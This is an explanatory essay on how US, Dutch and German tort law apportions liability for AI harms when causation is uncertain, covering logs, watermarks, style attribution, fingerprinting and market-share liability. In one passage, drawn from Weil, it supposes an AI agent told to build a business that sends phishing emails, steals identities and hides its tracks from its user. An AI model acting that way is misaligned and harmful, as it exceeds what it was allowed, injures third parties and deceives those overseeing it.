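# Apportioning liability for AI harms when no single developer can be identified as the cause

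## What a plaintiff must prove, and three ways proof of cause can fail

Tort law lets one party sue another for a civil wrong other than a breach of contract. It covers car accidents, medical malpractice, battery and injuries from defective products, as the law professor Gabriel Weil explained in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). The injured party who sues is the plaintiff, the party being sued is the defendant, and the usual remedy is money.

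Ordinarily, a plaintiff must show that the particular defendant caused the injury. AI models can make that very hard. Sometimes nobody knows whose model was involved, whether any model made a difference, or how much each of many models contributed. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, observed that writers on AI liability had largely avoided causation because it is so hard to decide whether AI caused or even contributed to a given accident.

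### The elements of a negligence claim

Most of the relevant law is American, and most of it concerns negligence, which is carelessness that injures someone. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) divides a negligence claim into duty, breach, cause (factual and proximate) and injury. State courts developed these rules case by case, so the wording varies, but the core is much the same across states.

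Duty is usually easy to prove. A company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract, as a commentary on frontier AI developers in the online legal publication Lawfare notes. So a person who has never used a chatbot can still sue over one. A developer breaches this duty when it takes less care than a reasonably prudent developer would have taken. On Choi's account, a developer cannot plead ignorance of a commonly used technique, but it need not adopt cutting-edge research.

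The plaintiff must also prove that the defendant's conduct caused the harm. The normal test, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), is but-for cause, meaning that the harm would not have happened without the conduct. California's jury instructions use a "substantial factor" test instead, but it is nearly the same. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. The defendant's negligence need not be the only cause, and a companion instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation*, covers negligence that combines with other causes, including innocent ones. Proximate cause is a further limit, which protects a defendant from liability when the link between conduct and injury is too remote or unforeseeable. A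 developer might invoke it after strangers have retrained its model into something quite different.

Breach and cause are separate findings, so a plaintiff can prove one without the other. After twelve-year-old Damechie Mitchell drowned in a California lake in 1985, a jury found that the defendants had been negligent but that their negligence was not a proximate cause of his death. In *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), the California Supreme Court disapproved the old jury instruction on cause because its wording could mislead jurors, but it still required plaintiffs to prove cause as well as breach.

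The plaintiff must prove all this by a preponderance of the evidence. Under a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, this means that a claim must be "more probably true than not true", or more than 50 per cent likely. A plaintiff who shows a 51 per cent chance that the defendant caused the harm therefore recovers the whole loss, while one who shows a 49 per cent chance recovers nothing.

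A plaintiff who succeeds receives compensatory damages, which are meant to make up for the loss. Courts can also award punitive damages, but only for malice or recklessness. The loss must also be of a kind that courts recognise. Bodily injury, property damage and a few informational harms such as defamation qualify, but courts often dismiss claims for purely economic loss. Some victims of AI-assisted fraud would face dismissal on that ground before a court considered cause.

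When several defendants caused the same injury, states differ on how much the plaintiff can collect from each. The two main rules are several liability and joint and several liability. Suppose a court awards $100,000 and finds the developer of a model 70 per cent at fault and the deployer, the company that built the model into a service, 30 per cent. The deployer is bankrupt. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the plaintiff collects $70,000 and bears the rest of the loss. Under joint and several liability, the plaintiff can collect all $100,000 from the developer, which may then seek $30,000 in contribution from the deployer but will probably recover little of it.

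Setting those percentages is difficult when many companies have worked on one system. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) describes a case in which one company supplies training data, another trains the base model, a third adapts it, a fourth deploys it, and a user then does harm with it. Each company's causal contribution is hard to prove. Joint and several liability spares the plaintiff some of that trouble, but it only determines who pays among defendants already proven to have caused the harm.

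### Hosted models and open weights

How a developer releases a model affects what evidence exists after a harm. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan describes the two main routes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A hosted model stays on computers the developer controls, and people use it through a website or a programming interface. The developer can log queries, watch for suspicious patterns, cut off a user and correct the model later. Other companies can often adapt a hosted model, but the developer still controls the adapted copy. With open weights, the developer publishes the model's trained numerical parameters, and anyone can download, copy, run and change them. A person with modest technical skill can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot see or reverse this. If a criminal then uses the model, the developer has no log to hand over, and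 the victim will find it harder to show which model the criminal used.

### Four suppliers, none above 50 per cent

Suppose four suppliers hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a market for AI models. One of their models certainly caused the plaintiff's harm, all four suppliers were careless in the same way, and no other evidence points to any of them. If market share is the best available guide to the odds, there is a 40 per cent chance that the largest supplier's model caused the harm and a 60 per cent chance that one of the others did, so the claim against the largest supplier fails. The other three are each even less likely to be the cause, so the plaintiff loses against all four, although one of them is certainly responsible.

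The result gets worse when the harm is repeated. Suppose 100 people each suffer the same $10,000 harm, for a total loss of $1 million. The largest supplier probably caused about 40 of these injuries and the smallest about 10, but none of the four suppliers pays anything, so the threat of liability gives them no reason to prevent further injuries.

A more concentrated market produces the opposite error. If one supplier held 60 per cent of the market, and a court accepted that share alone as proof, the supplier would pay for all 100 injuries, including the 40 or so that its competitors caused. In both cases, what a company pays depends on the structure of the market rather than the harm it did.

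### Three problems of proof

The four-supplier case is an example of the *indeterminate defendant* problem, in which one of several wrongdoers caused the harm but nobody can tell which. Suppose a pensioner loses her savings to a caller reading from a persuasive script, and investigators establish that an AI model wrote it but cannot tell which of several models did. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of AI for scams and fraud as well documented, though systematic data on its prevalence remain limited. In the pensioner's case, the wrong and the victim are known but the responsible developer is not, so a remedy has to spread the loss among its possible sources. Market-share liability, under which each maker pays in proportion to its share of the market, is the best-known attempt.

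In an *indeterminate plaintiff* case, the defendant is known but no one can tell which plaintiffs it harmed. Suppose a single developer releases a health chatbot, and hospital admissions for wrongly taken medicines among its users rise from 100 a year to 130, with nothing else changed. The chatbot is responsible for about 30 admissions, but no test can show which ones. For each of the 130 patients, the chance that the chatbot was to blame is 30 in 130, or about 23 per cent, so all of them lose. Dividing liability by market share does not help, because the developer has the whole market. The remedy that fits is proportional liability, which multiplies each patient's damages by the probability that the defendant caused the injury.

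*Combined harm* is different because better evidence might not solve it. Suppose dozens of models write thousands of false posts accusing a doctor of poisoning patients, and the sheer number of posts destroys the doctor's practice. Even if perfect records showed which model wrote each post, removing any one model's posts would not have saved the practice. Each developer can truthfully say that the harm would have happened without it, so under a strict but-for test each escapes liability. The doctor needs a way to measure contributions and a rule that makes each contributor pay for its part even when that part was not decisive. Climate litigants need the same things, since every emitter adds a little to global warming.

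The choice of a doctor as plaintiff matters because the claim needs a particular injured person. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, counts political disinformation and election interference among the harms that tort law cannot compensate at all, so a flood of false material gives rise to a claim only where it does someone a recognised injury, as defamation does. Weil also expects combined harm to be less typical of AI than of climate change. A given climate loss is extremely difficult to trace to a given emission, but he thinks AI harms will more often be traceable, if imperfectly, to a specific system and the people behind it. That seems plausible for a hosted agent that empties a bank account, but much less plausible for anonymous text.

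These problems can occur together, in which case the probabilities are multiplied. In the pensioner's case, suppose there is only a 50 per cent chance that any model wrote the script, since human fraudsters write scripts too. The four suppliers' probabilities then fall from 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent to 20, 15, 10 and 5. A court that divided her whole loss by market share would make the suppliers pay for the 50 per cent chance that a human wrote the script.

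### Showing that the careless part of the conduct caused the harm

A plaintiff who proves that a developer was careless and that its model did the damage must also prove that the damage would not have happened without the carelessness. Scholars call this requirement tortious-aspect causation.

When a fully autonomous car drives into a highway barrier, as Choi notes, nobody will doubt that the autonomous driving caused the crash. The dispute begins when the developer replies that additional safety measures could not have prevented the crash.

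Ramakrishnan's example is a model that gives physically harmful advice after its developer skipped some safety testing. The plaintiff must prove that the skipped tests would have revealed the flaw, that the developer would then have withheld the model or tried to repair it, that the repair would have worked on this kind of question, and that the plaintiff would not have been harmed. As a rough illustration, if each of these four steps is 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, all four together are only about 41 per cent likely, and the claim fails.

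*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) describes a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails and steals identities, and it hides its tracks so well that a careful user would notice nothing. The victims would have to prove that the developer failed to take some specific precaution that would have prevented the theft, "which may not be possible". They also cannot argue that the developer should have kept the model off the market, because current law does not treat refraining from building or deploying a system as a reasonable precaution, according to Weil's earlier summary of his position, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024). The opacity of the models makes proof harder still, because nobody can trace the causal chain inside the system from a missing test to a harmful output. Weil proposes strict liability,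 meaning liability without proof of carelessness, for a class of AI harms.

On breach, a court can judge a developer's testing, its release decisions and its product's accident record without looking inside the model, much as it judges a driver's carelessness without examining the driver's brain. Ramakrishnan makes this argument, and Abraham and Sharkey's *Untangling AI Liability* (2026) likewise holds that objective standards of reasonable conduct and product design can deal with many supposed black-box obstacles. For breach, these are fairly good answers to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which warns that AI's complexity can leave the facts of any negligence too unclear for the plaintiff to carry the burden of proof.

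Ramakrishnan concedes that tortious-aspect causation is the more serious concern, but he disputes Weil's premise that negligence law cannot reach the decision to release a dangerous model. On causation, he mainly replies that Weil overlooks how courts relax the ordinary rules of proof when those rules would shut out a whole category of plausible claims. For example, a plaintiff who sues a manufacturer for failing to warn of a danger can seldom prove that she would have read and obeyed a warning, so judges developed a "heeding presumption" that lets her reach the jury on fairly weak evidence. Judge Guido Calabresi went further in *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998). He reasoned that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers*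 (1962), a ship's captain made no attempt to rescue a crewman who had gone overboard and whom nobody had seen for more than five hours. The appeals court required full damages even though it was far from clear that a search would have found him alive.

A practical reason for this leniency is that juries usually decide breach and cause together in a single general verdict, so a judge who has seen strong evidence of carelessness can let a weak case on cause go forward. An AI developer that ignored its own safety staff would therefore get little benefit from doubts about what one more month of testing would have found. Ramakrishnan speculates that under Weil's alternative, in which carelessness would no longer officially matter, judges might apply the causation requirement more strictly and dismiss good cases against culpable developers earlier.

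Ramakrishnan seems to have the stronger argument on the narrow point, though this sort of leniency mostly gets a plaintiff to the jury, which can still reject the claim. It also works best when the defendant's identity is settled, as in *Gardner*, where everyone knew whose ship it was. Proof that a developer skimped on testing is a reason to be generous about what the tests would have revealed, but if four developers all skimped, it does not help show which of them produced the pensioner's fraud script. Strict liability leaves the same gap, because the plaintiff need not prove carelessness but must still show whose model did the harm.

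## When the model behind a harm can and cannot be identified

In the best-known AI injury suits, nobody disputes whose model was involved. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI* both concern teenagers who died by suicide after long exchanges with a chatbot, and each family knew which service the teenager had used and which company ran it. In *Garcia*, a federal trial court in Florida held in 2025 that the chatbot was a product, which allows product liability claims as well as negligence claims. In *Raine*, as Ramakrishnan reports, OpenAI answered that it had tested its GPT-4o model thoroughly before release and that the user had a pre-existing mental illness. The testing is relevant to breach and the illness to causation, but neither defence concerns whose model held the conversations.

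The defendant is also known in later suits. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that Charbel Habib, a Lebanese father, says the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his 15-year-old son's ChatGPT sessions. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group, filed the Habib suit and two others against OpenAI in San Francisco in October 2026. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the same week, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

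The suits are weak evidence of how often that problem arises, though, because people who cannot name a defendant seldom sue. They mainly show that the model is easier to identify when the person harmed was using the chatbot. The pensioner who lost her savings to a scripted phone call never used a model herself, so she has no account or chat history to show a court.

### Provider logs

A company that hosts a model can record who sent each query, when they sent it and what the model replied. If the injured person was the user, their account identifies the provider. The brand on an app may not reveal which model runs underneath, and *VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions that users of a hosted model can receive output from an inferior one without knowing it. The deployer's records should show which model was used.

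In the pensioner's case, a court would have to trace the model from the script. It could order every provider of hosted models to search its logs for the text, and a word-for-word match would be very strong proof. A failed search would prove much less, because the provider might have deleted the logs, a human might have written the script, or the model might have run on the fraudster's own computer, where no provider could record anything. Investigators would also need something close to the original text to search for, and a victim's memory of a phone call is not close enough.

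### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a provider adds to a model's text, images or other output so that a detector can find it later. Luan and colleagues describe a common method for text, the green-red scheme. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, software uses a secret key and the last few tokens to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the change, but anyone with the key can repeat the division and count the green tokens.

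If half the vocabulary is green at each step, an ordinary 200-token text should contain about 100 green tokens, and fewer than one in ten million such texts would contain 140 or more by chance. *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* (2026) tested GPT-2, an early language model, and found that 62 per cent of tokens were green under the right key, compared with 25 per cent under any other.

Watermark detection can be extremely accurate on unaltered text. Luan and colleagues' detector found the mark in 99.4 per cent of watermarked texts of 200 tokens and wrongly flagged six of a million unwatermarked texts. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues at Meta, 2026) uses a different method, in which the secret key steers the random choice among likely tokens without changing the odds of any of them. On a million unwatermarked Wikipedia passages, its false alarms never exceeded the set rate.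 In a harder test, on answers to 6,000 questions in five languages, it caught only 63.3 per cent of the watermarked answers, which averaged about 150 tokens, at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. Short texts give a weak signal, and so do predictable ones, because the watermark can act only where the model has a real choice of words.

Luan and colleagues found that paraphrasing substantially weakened every watermarking scheme they tested, which limits the method to fairly intact text. They also warn that a positive result is good evidence of origin only if the key has stayed with the provider and nobody has written the text to trigger the detector.

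Trust is also a problem because the provider usually keeps the watermark key secret, so outsiders have to rely on its detection service or its testimony, as Phan, Dang and colleagues point out in *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026). Google's SynthID system has marked more than ten billion pieces of content, but anyone checking a text has to upload it to a portal that Google runs. In a lawsuit, the company that operates the detector might also be the defendant. Luan and colleagues designed their protocol for this kind of conflict. The provider commits to a key in advance and attaches a cryptographic proof to each answer, so it can refuse to answer but cannot pass off a false result. If it refuses, a court could order it to cooperate.

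Detecting a watermark is also easier than working out which of many keys produced it. If a provider gave each customer a separate key, the detector would have to tell thousands of similar patterns apart. *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* shows that with 4,096 candidates, detection can be almost certain while attribution is still close to guesswork. The text needed for attribution grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so identifying one of 4,096 customers takes roughly six times as much text as identifying one of four suppliers. The difficulty of attribution therefore matters less for a claim against a developer than for a search for the fraudster.

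The larger gap is in open-weight models, because most watermarks come from the software that chooses each token, and people who run a model on their own machines control that software. Some researchers therefore try to build the watermark into the model itself. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) places it in the "experts" of a mixture-of-experts model, the specialised sub-networks that take turns handling the text. The detector found 92.5 per cent of watermarked 300-token texts on average, at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. The result is promising, but the error rate is far higher than for the best watermarks on hosted models, and the watermark made the models slightly worse at writing code. Phan and colleagues add that further training, merging and distillation can all weaken watermarks of this kind.

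### Attribution by style

If there is no log or watermark, investigators can compare the text with the way different models write. They might first check whether a model wrote it at all. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested how well leading general-purpose models could do this with a simple prompt and no tools. On a collection of about 36,000 documents, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97 per cent of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. That would remove most of the doubt about whether a human wrote the pensioner's script. Detection is harder when a model has written or polished prose based on a person's ideas, as it would if a fraudster asked it to improve his own script. Even the best detector recognised the AI prose in such mixed texts only 81 per cent of the time.

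The researchers then tested whether five detectors, given no list of candidates, could name the model that wrote a text. They collected 75 stories, news articles and opinion pieces from each of 34 models, made by 11 companies. The figures below are the percentages of texts each detector attributed correctly.

| Detector | Right company, for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI texts | Right company, for texts from the other eight | Exact model, all texts |
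|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8 | 35.1 | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8 | 19.8 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5 | 12.0 | 7.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

In a lawsuit, identifying the company matters more than identifying the exact model, because the company is the defendant. The exact model still matters for proving breach, since a plaintiff has to show which tests or safeguards the developer skipped before releasing it. The detectors are much less helpful for identifying the exact model. Claude Fable 5.2 named it correctly for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026.

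The near-perfect scores in the first column give the chance that a detector attributes a text to Anthropic when Claude wrote it. A court needs the chance that Claude wrote a text when the detector attributes it to Anthropic, which can be far lower. The three best detectors attributed to Anthropic at least 89 per cent of texts from two Chinese open-weight models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Suppose a text is equally likely to have come from Claude or Kimi K3, and the detector attributes 98 per cent of Claude texts and 89 per cent of Kimi texts to Anthropic. If it attributes this text to Anthropic, the chance that Claude wrote it is 98 in 187, or about 52 per cent. If GLM-5.3 is a third, equally likely source, the chance falls to about 36 per cent, so Anthropic is probably the wrong defendant.

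Desai and colleagues think the confusion may come from distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. The new model can pick up the original's style along with its abilities. Anthropic has publicly accused both companies of distilling Claude.

*Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes ATLAS, a specialised tool for identifying which family of models wrote a text. ATLAS uses a separate copy of a small language model for each family, adjusted to predict that family's writing. It compares how well each copy predicts the text, token by token, and picks the family whose copy does best. It was trained on texts from five families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama), so random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. ATLAS was right 99.7 per cent of the time on the kinds of text and model versions it had trained on. Accuracy fell to 84.3 per cent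 on newer versions, and to 74.3 per cent when the subject matter and writing prompt changed too. That last figure is probably the best guide to a real dispute, where the text is unlikely to resemble the training data and the model may be newer than the versions used in training.

ATLAS also chooses only from a fixed list of candidates, and a tool like this can return a confident answer even if the real source is not on the list. Both studies included Moonshot's model Kimi K2.6. Claude Fable 5.2, which could name any company, correctly named Moonshot for 77 per cent of the model's texts. A version of ATLAS limited to GPT, Claude and Gemini matched 85.2 per cent of the model's texts to Claude. Ko and colleagues present this as a finding about resemblance and do not claim that Claude wrote the texts, but a litigant might mistake the match for proof of authorship.

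### Tracing a modified model to its parent

Fingerprint tests, or provenance tests, check whether a given model descends from another. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes them from watermarks, which a developer must add in advance. A fingerprint uses features the model already has, so an investigator can look for it afterwards. Some tests compare the models' internal numbers, while others compare only their answers.

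According to *Stemma* (2026), derived models often inherit small patterns in how the parent responds, and independently trained models are less likely to reproduce them, so these patterns can help identify the parent. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) searches for prompts that make a base model consistently prefer one token over another, then checks whether a suspect model has the same preferences. It tested five base models against about 700 suspects and set the threshold for a match using models unrelated to the base model, which is a sensible way to limit false accusations.

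These tests could identify a model's origin in some cases. If the police seize the fraudster's laptop and find a model on it, a fingerprint could show that the model was derived from a particular company's open weights. But the tests require the model, or at least a way to query it, and most victims have only its output.

Four kinds of model are especially hard to trace, for different reasons.

A locally run copy of an open model leaves no provider log, and its output may carry no watermark. Nothing in the text reveals who ran the model. If the copy is unmodified, the style of its text may still point to the original developer, although the detectors above were weak on most open models.

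A fine-tuned copy is an open or licensed model that someone has trained further on new data. The extra training can blur the signals that a test relies on, and *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (2025) lists better detection of fine-tuned and compressed models as future work. A correct match identifies only the parent model, so if the harmful behaviour came from the extra training, the plaintiff still has to find out who did that training.

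A merged model combines the weights of two or more parent models, so it may trace back to several developers. *modelDNA* (2026) aims to break such a model down into its parents by sampling their weights. Even a full list of parents would not show which one supplied the harmful ability, or whether all of them were needed. The problem then starts to look like combined harm.

When a model has been trained on another model's outputs, the evidence can point to the wrong company. Ko and colleagues tested ATLAS on six distilled models with known teachers, and it matched every one to the right teacher. Sander and colleagues found that their watermark also survives distillation, so a student model carries a trace of the teacher's mark. Both results would help a developer prove that a rival had copied its model. But they could mislead an injured person, because the company that the text seems to identify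 may have had no part in building or releasing the student model, and may itself be a victim of the copying.

### Whether a score could carry the burden of proof

To decide whether a claim is more likely than not, a court has to consider how likely the claim was before the test as well as how accurate the test is. The calculation is easiest in odds. The odds after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the rate of correct detections divided by the rate of false ones.

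Phan and colleagues give an example in which 0.1 per cent of a million documents carry a watermark, and a detector finds 90 per cent of them with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. The detector produces about 900 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so a flagged document has only a 47.4 per cent chance of carrying the watermark. That would fail the preponderance standard, even though the detector is very accurate.

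The starting odds are better in a lawsuit than in a search through a million random documents. In the pensioner's case, the smallest of the four suppliers has 10 per cent of the market. If a model certainly wrote the script, the odds before the test that it was this supplier's model are 1 to 9. The same detector has a likelihood ratio of 900, so a positive result raises the odds to 100 to 1, or a probability of about 99 per cent. Even if there was a 50 per cent chance before the test that a human wrote the script, the probability is still about 98 per cent. A clear watermark in an intact text could therefore comfortably meet the standard, provided that the published error rates hold for that kind of text and nobody else had the key.

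Style is weaker proof. Suppose ATLAS picks out the same small supplier from five candidates, with the 74.3 per cent accuracy it achieved under the hardest conditions, and its mistakes are spread evenly across the other four model families. The likelihood ratio is then about 12, which raises a prior chance of 10 per cent to about 56 per cent. The plaintiff would narrowly win, but only if the list of candidates is complete, because one unlisted open model with a similar style could bring the figure back below 50 per cent.

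Tests can also make some suppliers less likely to be responsible without identifying the one that was. Suppose the largest supplier, with 40 per cent of the market, is the only one that watermarks its text, and the detector finds no watermark in the script. The chance that this supplier was responsible drops to about 6 per cent, while the chances for the other three rise from 30, 20 and 10 per cent to about 47, 31 and 16. The pensioner would still lose against all four, because none of them reaches 50 per cent.

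A plaintiff would combine such scores with other evidence, such as payment records, a seized computer or the fraudster's testimony. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models with Learned Foresight and Balanced Bands* (2026) likewise advises against acting on a single watermark detection without other evidence. A log match or an intact watermark can probably identify a developer to the civil standard of proof. A style score alone will more often produce a shortlist, especially when open models are among the suspects. The problem of the indeterminate defendant in AI is therefore concentrated in harms by third parties using models that no provider hosts.

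### The incentive to be untraceable

Developers influence how much of this evidence exists. Ramakrishnan argues that victims find it harder to prove that a criminal used an open model than a logged one, so requiring them to prove cause gives developers a reason to choose open release, even though it is riskier for everyone else.

Strict liability would not remove this incentive, because it also requires proof of cause. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law at least provides a counterweight, since a jury might find the developer careless for choosing the riskier release without a good reason. That counterweight seems fairly weak in the cases that matter most here, because a developer will not face a finding on carelessness if nobody can connect its model to the attack.

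It is hard to say how much this incentive affects real decisions. Developers publish weights for commercial and scientific reasons, and avoiding a possible lawsuit may matter little by comparison. But the incentive also applies to hosted models, where the decisions are smaller and less visible, such as how long to keep logs or whether to watermark text. If only one of four suppliers marks its output, that supplier is the only one victims can easily sue. Some laws now require marking or record-keeping, which reduces this disadvantage.

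Lior suggests that market-share liability could instead encourage AI companies to document and track the products they release. Under the ordinary rule, a supplier that nobody can trace pays nothing, so good records mostly help the people suing it. Under market-share liability, the supplier pays for a share of the untraceable harm, so good records could help it prove that it did not cause the harm. In the earlier example of 100 victims who each lose $10,000, a supplier with 40 per cent of the market would owe $400,000. If it could prove from its logs that its model had caused only 10 of the injuries, and the court accepted that defence, it would owe $100,000.

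The incentive to keep records is uneven, however. A supplier whose model had caused 70 of the injuries would rather have no records and pay the $400,000. Safer suppliers would put some pressure on it, because each one that clears itself leaves fewer candidates for the remaining injuries. Open-weight developers have no usage logs to improve, so the rule would improve records most at hosted providers, whose models are already the easiest to trace.

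## Alternative liability, concerted action and industry-wide liability

Often the best evidence narrows the cause of a victim's injury to a few parties but doesn't show which one was responsible. Courts faced this problem long before AI, and in a few situations they let the victim win anyway. Under alternative liability, each careless defendant must prove that it did not cause the harm. Under concerted action, people who agree on a wrongful course of conduct are all liable for what any of them does. Industry-wide liability applies to makers of a dangerous product who jointly controlled its risks. Any of these doctrines can make one defendant pay all the damages for an injury it may not have caused, so courts apply them only under strict conditions.

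### Two hunters and one pellet

In November 1945, Charles Summers went quail hunting with Harold Tice and a man named Simonson. A bird rose between Summers and the other two, who both fired in his direction from 75 yards away. One pellet hit him in the right eye and another in the upper lip. The eye injury was the main factor in the damages, and that pellet came from only one gun.

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), the Supreme Court of California upheld a judgment against two men who had carelessly fired towards Summers, although nobody could prove whose shot had hit him. There was a 50 per cent chance that it was either man's, just short of the preponderance standard, so both could have escaped liability even though one of them had certainly shot him. The court therefore required each man to prove that he had not caused the injury. Neither could, so each was liable for the whole loss, and the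 court left them to divide it between themselves.

The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, includes the same rule. The plaintiff must prove that every defendant acted wrongfully and that one of them caused the harm. The defendants must also have acted at about the same time and created much the same risk.

Courts disagree about whether alternative liability requires the defendants to know more than the plaintiff about who caused the harm. New York's highest court, in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1989), described the rule as a way to get defendants to disclose what they know, which generally works only if they have better information. The Supreme Court of California had already rejected that requirement in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), because nothing suggested that the two hunters in the Summers case knew whose pellet had hit him. California's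 seems the better reading of that case. But the New York court's reasoning would matter a great deal for AI, since a company that hosts a model may have logs the victim has not seen.

The two courts agreed that the rule needs a small group. Both cases concerned diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage and that later caused cancer in some of the daughters exposed to it before birth. The California court counted about 200 companies that had made the drug, only five of which were defendants in the appeal. If every maker was equally likely to have supplied a given mother, there was a 2.5 per cent chance that the supplier was among the five, and a 0.5 per cent chance that it was any particular one of them. By comparison, a hunter who pays in full has at least a 50 per cent chance of having caused the injury.

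This is also why all the suspects normally have to be before the court. If one is missing, the defendants may all be innocent of the injury and may have no way to prove it. Many DES makers had gone out of business by the time the daughters fell ill, so the California court adapted the hunting rule into market-share liability.

### The Dutch and German rules

The Dutch Supreme Court was willing to hold makers of the same drug, DES, jointly and severally liable. Six women had sued ten makers, and the lower courts had dismissed their claims. The court's Advocate General, who advises it on the law, favoured dividing liability by market share. In its judgment of 9 October 1992, published as *DES-arrest; alternatieve aansprakelijkheid van producenten van geneesmiddelen* (1993), the court instead relied on article 6:99 of the Dutch Civil Code, under which each maker could owe a woman her whole loss.

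A company with a small share of the market would then have to pursue the other makers for their parts, and would bear the cost if they had gone bankrupt. The judgment settled only causation, according to *Productie 1 bij verzoekschrift artikel 907*, a document from the later settlement that the Dutch judiciary published. The women still had to prove the rest of their case, including that the makers had acted wrongfully.

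German law has a similar rule in section 830 of its Civil Code, with much tighter conditions. Thiede (2013), in *Defective Pharmaceuticals and Indeterminate Tortfeasors*, explains that the claimant must prove every element of a wrong by each defendant except causation. There must be no doubt that one of them caused the harm, and each defendant's conduct must have been capable of causing it alone. The rule does not apply if the injury might have had an innocent source, such as an existing illness. German judges demand practical certainty, so even an overwhelming likelihood is not enough.

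Thiede concludes that a DES claim would most probably fail in Germany, but adds that German victims might seldom need the rule. Doctors there prescribe a specific product, pharmacies have limited freedom to substitute another, and both the prescription and any substitution stay on record for years, so a victim could usually find out who made the drug. Someone harmed by a hosted AI model could usually identify its developer too, if the host kept good logs.

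### A harm traced to one of two models

Suppose investigators rule out a human author and narrow the source of the pensioner's fraud script down to two equally likely models. If both developers were careless towards people like her, the case looks a lot like the hunting accident, and an American court could make each developer prove that its model did not write the script.

The pensioner may find it hard to prove that both developers were careless. The hunters did the same thing at the same moment, but AI developers test and release their models in different ways. If one developer took reasonable precautions against fraud and the other took none, the rule does not apply. The pensioner can then show only a 50 per cent chance that the careless developer caused her loss, so she loses a claim that could have succeeded if both had been careless.

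Firing towards Summers was the careless act, so the only question about causation was who had fired the pellet, and the court dealt with that. The pensioner would also have to show that a missing test or safeguard would have prevented the fraud, and *Summers* does not obviously help her do that.

Shifting the burden of proof would affect hosted and open-weight models very differently. If both models are hosted and both companies kept complete logs, a search should identify the source, and neither company has to pay for harm caused by the other's model. If one model is hosted and the other has open weights, the hosting company can search its logs, find no match and leave the case. The open-weight developer has no logs to search and could owe the whole loss.

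That would partly reverse the incentive to be untraceable, although the developer would still have a defense if it had not been careless in releasing the weights.

The pensioner would find it harder to recover damages under German law. If there were even a 10 per cent chance that a human wrote the script, she could not exclude an innocent source, and her claim against the two developers would fail. Style detectors would rarely give a German judge the certainty that section 830 requires, though a log match or a clear watermark might.

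### Why copying a competitor is not an agreement

Drag racing is the standard example of concerted action. If two drivers race on a public road and one hits a pedestrian, both are liable, even though it is known whose car hit the pedestrian, because they agreed to the race that created the danger. A defendant therefore cannot escape liability by proving that somebody else's car, gun or product caused the harm, whereas under alternative liability it could.

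A person can be liable for concerted action based on an unspoken agreement, or for knowingly giving substantial help or encouragement to someone else's wrongdoing. Similar behaviour alone is not enough, and the DES plaintiffs could not show more than that.

The plaintiffs alleged that the drug's makers had relied on each other's tests, copied each other's marketing and used a common formula. The Supreme Court of California said that the formula was a scientific constant that the law required makers to follow, and that companies in every industry learn from their competitors. It reasoned that if imitation were enough, almost any manufacturer could be liable for the defective products of its whole industry. The court also doubted that companies could "assist" one another in failing to do something, such as test a drug.

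In *Bichler v. Lilly*, an earlier New York DES case, the trial judge loosened the test for concerted action by letting the jury treat deliberate parallel conduct as a substitute for agreement. The verdict stood because the defendant had not objected. When the New York Court of Appeals considered the theory on its merits in *Hymowitz*, it refused to adopt it. Michigan's highest court, almost alone, left concerted action in a DES case as a question of fact.

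AI developers often copy each other. Suppose the four suppliers in the pensioner's case all use the same public tests, train their models to refuse similar requests, and skip an expensive fraud check because none of their competitors runs it. Each may be negligent, since a common practice can still be careless. But to establish concerted action, the pensioner must show that they agreed to skip the check.

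Internal messages could change that if they showed that executives at the four companies had promised one another to leave out the check so that nobody would lose time before release. All four companies could then be liable for the fraud, whichever model wrote the script. The rule on knowing assistance might also apply to a cloud company that kept running a customer's model after learning that the customer sold it to fraudsters.

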